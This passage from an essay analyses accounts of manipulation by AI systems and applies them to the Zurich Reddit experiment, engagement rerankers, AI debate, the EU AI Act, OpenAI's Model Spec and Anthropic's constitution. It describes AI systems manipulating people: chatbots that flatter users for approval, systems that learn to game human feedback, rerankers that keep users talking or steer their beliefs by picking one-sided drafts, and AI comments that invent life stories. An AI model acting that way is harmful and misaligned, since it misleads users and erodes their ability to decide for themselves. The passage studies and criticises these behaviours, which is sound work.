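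Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The Zurich experiment fits this definition well. But as Klenk points out, the definition has to specify what is hidden. It could be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the message was produced. If hiding how the message was produced is enough, any influence from undisclosed AI text counts as manipulative, however good its arguments.

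Some manipulation also seems to be done openly. Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." The user can see exactly what the message is meant to do, yet many people would call a guilt trip manipulative.

Klenk prefers to define manipulation by indifference to whether the other person ends up with good reasons. On this account, people manipulate someone when they choose a way of influencing them because it works, rather than to show them good reasons. A manipulator need not hide anything or wish anyone harm.

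Micah Carroll, Alan Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, organize the subject around four properties:

- **Incentive:** the system's objective rewards it for changing the person.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were pursuing that change.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the person ends up worse off.

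The proposed definition requires the first three but not harm, so a system could manipulate someone for that person's own good. Because the definition says "as if", an observer can check whether a system behaves as one pursuing the change would be expected to, without settling whether a program can really intend anything.

The fourth account defines deception and manipulation by their effect on the listener. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) calls a statement deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions (roughly, with the relevant information and enough time to think), and manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions. He intends this as a stricter standard than people ordinarily apply to one another.

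Tarsney's account resembles the gain in accuracy defined at the start, but it measures distance from r, the probability that the listener would give a claim under semi-ideal conditions. A reply that moves the listener from p to q reduces this distance by |p − r| − |q − r|, and the reply is deceptive if the result is negative. For example, someone who starts at 0.3, would reach 0.2 after studying the evidence, and moves to 0.6 after a chat ends up 0.3 farther from r.

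This version can apply to political questions that have no correct answer, as long as there is some view the listener would reach with more information. It also covers the true but misleading recovery figures for the useless cold supplement. But nobody can observe r. A researcher could estimate it by giving people balanced information and a week to think, but the estimate would depend on who chose the information.

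### The argument from indifference

Klenk's criterion supports a general argument against effect-based selection:

1. A pure effect selector ranks replies only by the forecast reaction, without regard to whether they give the listener good reasons.
2. Influence chosen without regard to whether it gives good reasons is manipulative.
3. Pure selection for effect is therefore manipulative, even when the reply it selects is true.

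The conclusion also covers true replies, as the flattering chatbot shows. Suppose a business plan is excellent, and a chatbot that selects replies for approval says so. The owner hears the truth, but the chatbot would have said the same about a plan with a fatal flaw.

Suppose the chatbot praises 95% of sound plans and 90% of flawed ones. An owner who was 50% confident that a plan is sound should be only 51% confident after the praise. If the chatbot praised 95% of sound plans and 10% of flawed ones, the same praise would justify about 90% confidence. The owner probably treats the praise as this stronger evidence, and the approval-ranked system benefits from the mistake.

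An operator could also test the scorer with pairs of messages in which the user stays the same but the facts change, such as a sound plan and a flawed one from equally hopeful owners. If the scorer favors praise over criticism by the same margin in both cases, its scores don't depend on whether the praise is deserved. The pairs need labeled facts, which the operator could create by inserting errors into good plans.

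#### Whether effect selectors ignore reasons

One objection is that choosing replies by their predicted effect can still favor good reasons, because listeners respond to reasons. For example, if a judge can check quotations, a scorer that predicts the judge's vote will favor replies that quote accurately.

A defender of the argument can answer that the scorer favors good reasons only while they work. If the listener stopped checking quotations, the same scorer would favor whatever worked. This is a fair answer about the selector's aim, but the objection still matters in practice, because how often an indifferent selector sends bad reasons depends on how well the listener can recognize them.

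Few real systems select purely for effect. Developers may have trained the drafting model to be honest, and the system can only choose from the drafts that model writes. If one draft in a hundred relies on a dishonest appeal and such drafts always rank first, a system that chooses among 16 drafts sends a dishonest one about 15% of the time, because all 16 are honest in the other 85% of cases.

#### A doctor, an evacuation and a one-sided reply

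Some cases are harder for the claim that indifferent influence is always manipulative. For example, a doctor has to tell a patient that a tumor is malignant. She thinks of a blunt wording and a gentle one, both accurate, and picks the gentle one because the patient will take it better. She is choosing by predicted reaction, but only among accurate wordings, and partly so that a frightened person can absorb the facts. The argument doesn't imply that she is manipulating the patient, because she doesn't choose purely by effect.

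Another doctor might choose the same gentle words only to avoid a complaint, and would have told a comforting lie if that had worked better. Under the indifference criterion, he is a manipulator, although his patient leaves just as well informed as the first doctor's. This makes sense if manipulation is about how one person treats another, but less sense if the concept is meant to protect listeners from false beliefs and bad choices, since neither doctor would count as a manipulator under Tarsney's comparison.

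An urgent evacuation message is a harder case for the criterion. When a wildfire is twenty minutes away, an emergency service may send whatever true message gets the most residents to leave, as the operators in the evacuation study tried to do. The most effective message may be "Leave now," with no explanation. If the service chose it only because it works, the warning seems to count as manipulative under the criterion.

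One response is to accept that the warning is manipulative and argue that the manipulation is justified. Klenk could give this response, because he treats what manipulation is and when it is wrong as separate questions. A better response is that the service does respond to reasons when it decides whether to send the message. It sends the message only when there is a fire, so the warning itself is good evidence of danger. If it sent the same message on days without a fire to see how many people would obey, residents would have grounds to complain of manipulation.

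The evacuation case suggests checking the whole process for a response to reasons, including the steps before the ranking. A system that discards false and misleading drafts and then ranks the rest by predicted effect resembles the emergency service or the first doctor. The argument applies with full force only when reasons play no part in any other step.

Whether a true but one-sided reply misleads depends on what the user asked for. Suppose a chatbot arguing for a new tram line mentions shorter journeys and cleaner air, both real benefits, but leaves out the cost because mentioning it would make the reply less persuasive. If the user asked for the best case in favor, the omission is part of what they requested, and they know to look elsewhere for the other side. The same reply would mislead a user who asked whether the tram line was a good idea.

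Indifference in the ranking can't explain the difference between the two conversations, because the words and the scorer can be identical in both. The difference comes from what the user understands about the reply, which hidden influence and Tarsney's comparison both capture better than indifference does. The job applicant is also a problem for the indifference account, since people wear suits to interviews mainly because it works. Perhaps the suit gives the employer a reason by showing that the applicant takes the job seriously, but plenty of harmless influence gives no reason.

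Defining manipulation as indifference to truth is therefore too broad. The argument still rebuts one common defense of choosing replies by their effect, that a particular reply happened to be true, because a system deserves no credit for a reply's truth if it would have sent the same reply had it been false.

### Where the verdicts differ

The four accounts agree about some features of real systems and disagree about others.

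| Account | Zurich comments | Engagement reranker | AI debater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulative | Depends on what users have to know | Not manipulative |
| Indifference | Probably manipulative | Manipulative if nothing else constrains it | Manipulative alone, but perhaps not within a debate |
| Incentive, intent and covertness | Manipulative | Borderline | Not manipulative |
| Semi-ideal conditions | Depends on the comment | Depends on the reply | Depends on the side |

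All four count against the Zurich comments that invented a life story. The influence was hidden, and making up a sexual assault is not an attempt to show someone good reasons. A poster who learned that the survivor didn't exist would presumably give the testimony no weight. But some comments may have made sound arguments without any personal story. By Tarsney's standard, such a comment could bring the poster closer to a well-informed view of the subject, even though the poster was wrong about who wrote it.

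The accounts disagree more about the imagined version, in which the comments carry an AI label and contain no lies. The label reveals most of what was hidden, unless readers also need to know about the fifteen rejected drafts. Under the indifference criterion, the ranking still counts as manipulation if the judge ranked only for persuasiveness. Under Tarsney's comparison, the answer depends on the individual comment.

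One of Tarsney's remedies is a demanding form of transparency, in which people who publish AI text disclose the model and prompts used to produce it. For reranked text, they would also have to disclose the scorer. A reader who saw only the prompt "write an honest reply" would not know that the scorer had rejected every draft that conceded a point.

With an engagement reranker such as Chai's, users know they are talking to a chatbot, but they may not know that it selects replies to keep them talking. Whether this is hidden influence depends on whether users need to know only the first fact or also the second. The scorer creates an incentive to influence users because it rewards changing what they do. But a scorer that predicts only the next few messages hardly behaves as if it had a plan to change anyone. A system rewarded for engagement over months might, for example by discouraging a user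 from calling a friend. Under Tarsney's comparison, a chat would be manipulative if it continued only because of a false claim about the friend, but not if the user would still choose it after thinking it over.

A debater in the experiments described earlier also sends whichever argument is most likely to win. But the judge knows that both sides are trying to win, so the influence is hardly covert. The debater itself is indifferent to good reasons, but the people who set up the debate care about them, because they expect the contest to expose bad arguments.

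Applying Tarsney's account to each statement separately gives an awkward result. The debater with the wrong answer counts as manipulative and the one with the right answer does not, although the judge needs both for the contest to work. Applying the account to the whole exchange gives a more sensible result, since judges in several of those experiments ended up more accurate.

The indifference criterion and Tarsney's comparison are the most useful pair for someone reviewing a selection system. An auditor can apply the indifference criterion to a scorer before the system sends any replies, using the test with sound and flawed plans. Tarsney's comparison requires evidence about what listeners came to believe, but it can detect harm from a scorer that passed the earlier test.

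### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2, 2025. It bans an AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Their objective or effect is to materially distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
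- As a result, someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban therefore depends on both the method and the harm. The article doesn't require intent to harm, because distorting behavior can be the system's effect rather than its objective. Although the article uses the word "purposefully", the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques without anyone meaning it to, according to the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025. One of their examples is a system that learns to game human feedback in training, as happened with the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' study.

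The guidelines also separate manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and gives people accurate, relevant information so that they can decide for themselves. This combines the concerns about whether influence is hidden and whether it gives people good reasons. Neither ranking replies by predicted effect nor ordinary advertising is unlawful in itself.

The requirement of significant harm excludes most of the cases in this section. Awarding a delta on Reddit is a minor decision, and it would be hard to show that a changed opinion about teachers' pay had seriously harmed anyone. The damage to the forum's trust is a more plausible harm, but it came from people learning about the experiment, not from a decision that the comments had distorted. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and the Zurich experiment began before the ban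 applied. For these reasons, the article probably did not cover the experiment.

An engagement reranker could fall within a legal ban on manipulation if, for example, it repeatedly selected replies that persuaded users to stop taking a medicine. A regulator would have to show that the replies impaired the users' ability to decide and that this impairment caused the harm. That would be difficult with the records most companies keep, because a log of sent replies doesn't include the drafts the reranker rejected.

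Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban might not cover a chatbot that learned to single out lonely or gullible users.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, sets no threshold of significant harm for manipulation. The October 2025 version says OpenAI will not allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026 but left these principles unchanged, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Repeating the Zurich experiment with OpenAI's models would probably violate them, because the experiment combined personal targeting with more than a thousand posts.

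The 2026 version organizes the Spec around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. By default, the model should approach questions objectively. A user or developer can ask it to argue for one side, but it shouldn't take a side merely because the user would probably like to hear it. This is also the difference between the two tram-line conversations, where the same one-sided reply is misleading only if nobody asked for it.

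The new Spec also comes close to rejecting selection by approval. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails in the cases where people most need its abilities. Under the Spec, the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or more time to think. Someone about to send an angry email, for example, might regret it later.

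This is much like Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions, but with a limit. GPT may raise such considerations, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. A chatbot that secretly chose its replies to lead people to the opinion it expected them to reach after reflection could meet Tarsney's standard and still break this rule.

The Spec mainly sets standards for the model's conduct and for how people use it. It gives less guidance on borderline cases than its length suggests. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants when its values conflict. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

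### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a rule on manipulation that limits how Claude may persuade people. Claude may use evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. So Claude could give an accurate warning about a fire even if it frightened people, but could not invent a deadline in a sales chat.

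The constitution also has a test for covertness. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that the person would be upset to discover, it should take this as a sign of manipulation. The Zurich comments clearly fail this test, since many members were upset when they found out.

Anthropic also considers it deceptive to create a false impression through selective emphasis or technically true statements. Claude can still choose compassionate wording, as the doctor did, and can write a one-sided essay on request. Harm to the user matters mostly in the rules for businesses that build products on Claude. These businesses can restrict what Claude does, but they can't have it manipulate users against the users' interests.

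### Rules for the model and rules for the selector

Both companies' documents are mainly about what the model writes, and a separate scorer can defeat their purpose just by choosing among the model's drafts. Suppose a model drafts sixteen honest replies about the tram line. Fourteen mention the cost, and two leave it out for brevity. Each draft might be acceptable alone. But a scorer trained on how much replies shift users' beliefs could pick one of the two shorter drafts every time. Users would then almost never hear about the cost, even though the model wasn't trying to hide it.

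The companies can also apply their principles to the selector. Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to rank possible responses, and that these rankings can help train later models. Claude then ranks replies by a written standard instead of by the user's reaction. This may still work imperfectly. In the experiment with Claude described earlier, a preference model trained to favor honest and harmless replies did little to reduce replies that could weaken users' judgment. Neither company controls the programs that outside developers use to rank its model's drafts.

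An outside developer can also lie to the model, as the Zurich researchers did about users' consent. A model that follows every rule against manipulation may still help if the developer says the listener has agreed to take part. The AI Act avoids this weakness because it applies to the people who supply and operate the whole system, including the scorer, and what they told the model is no defense. But the Act requires proof of significant harm, which the companies' rules on manipulation generally do not.
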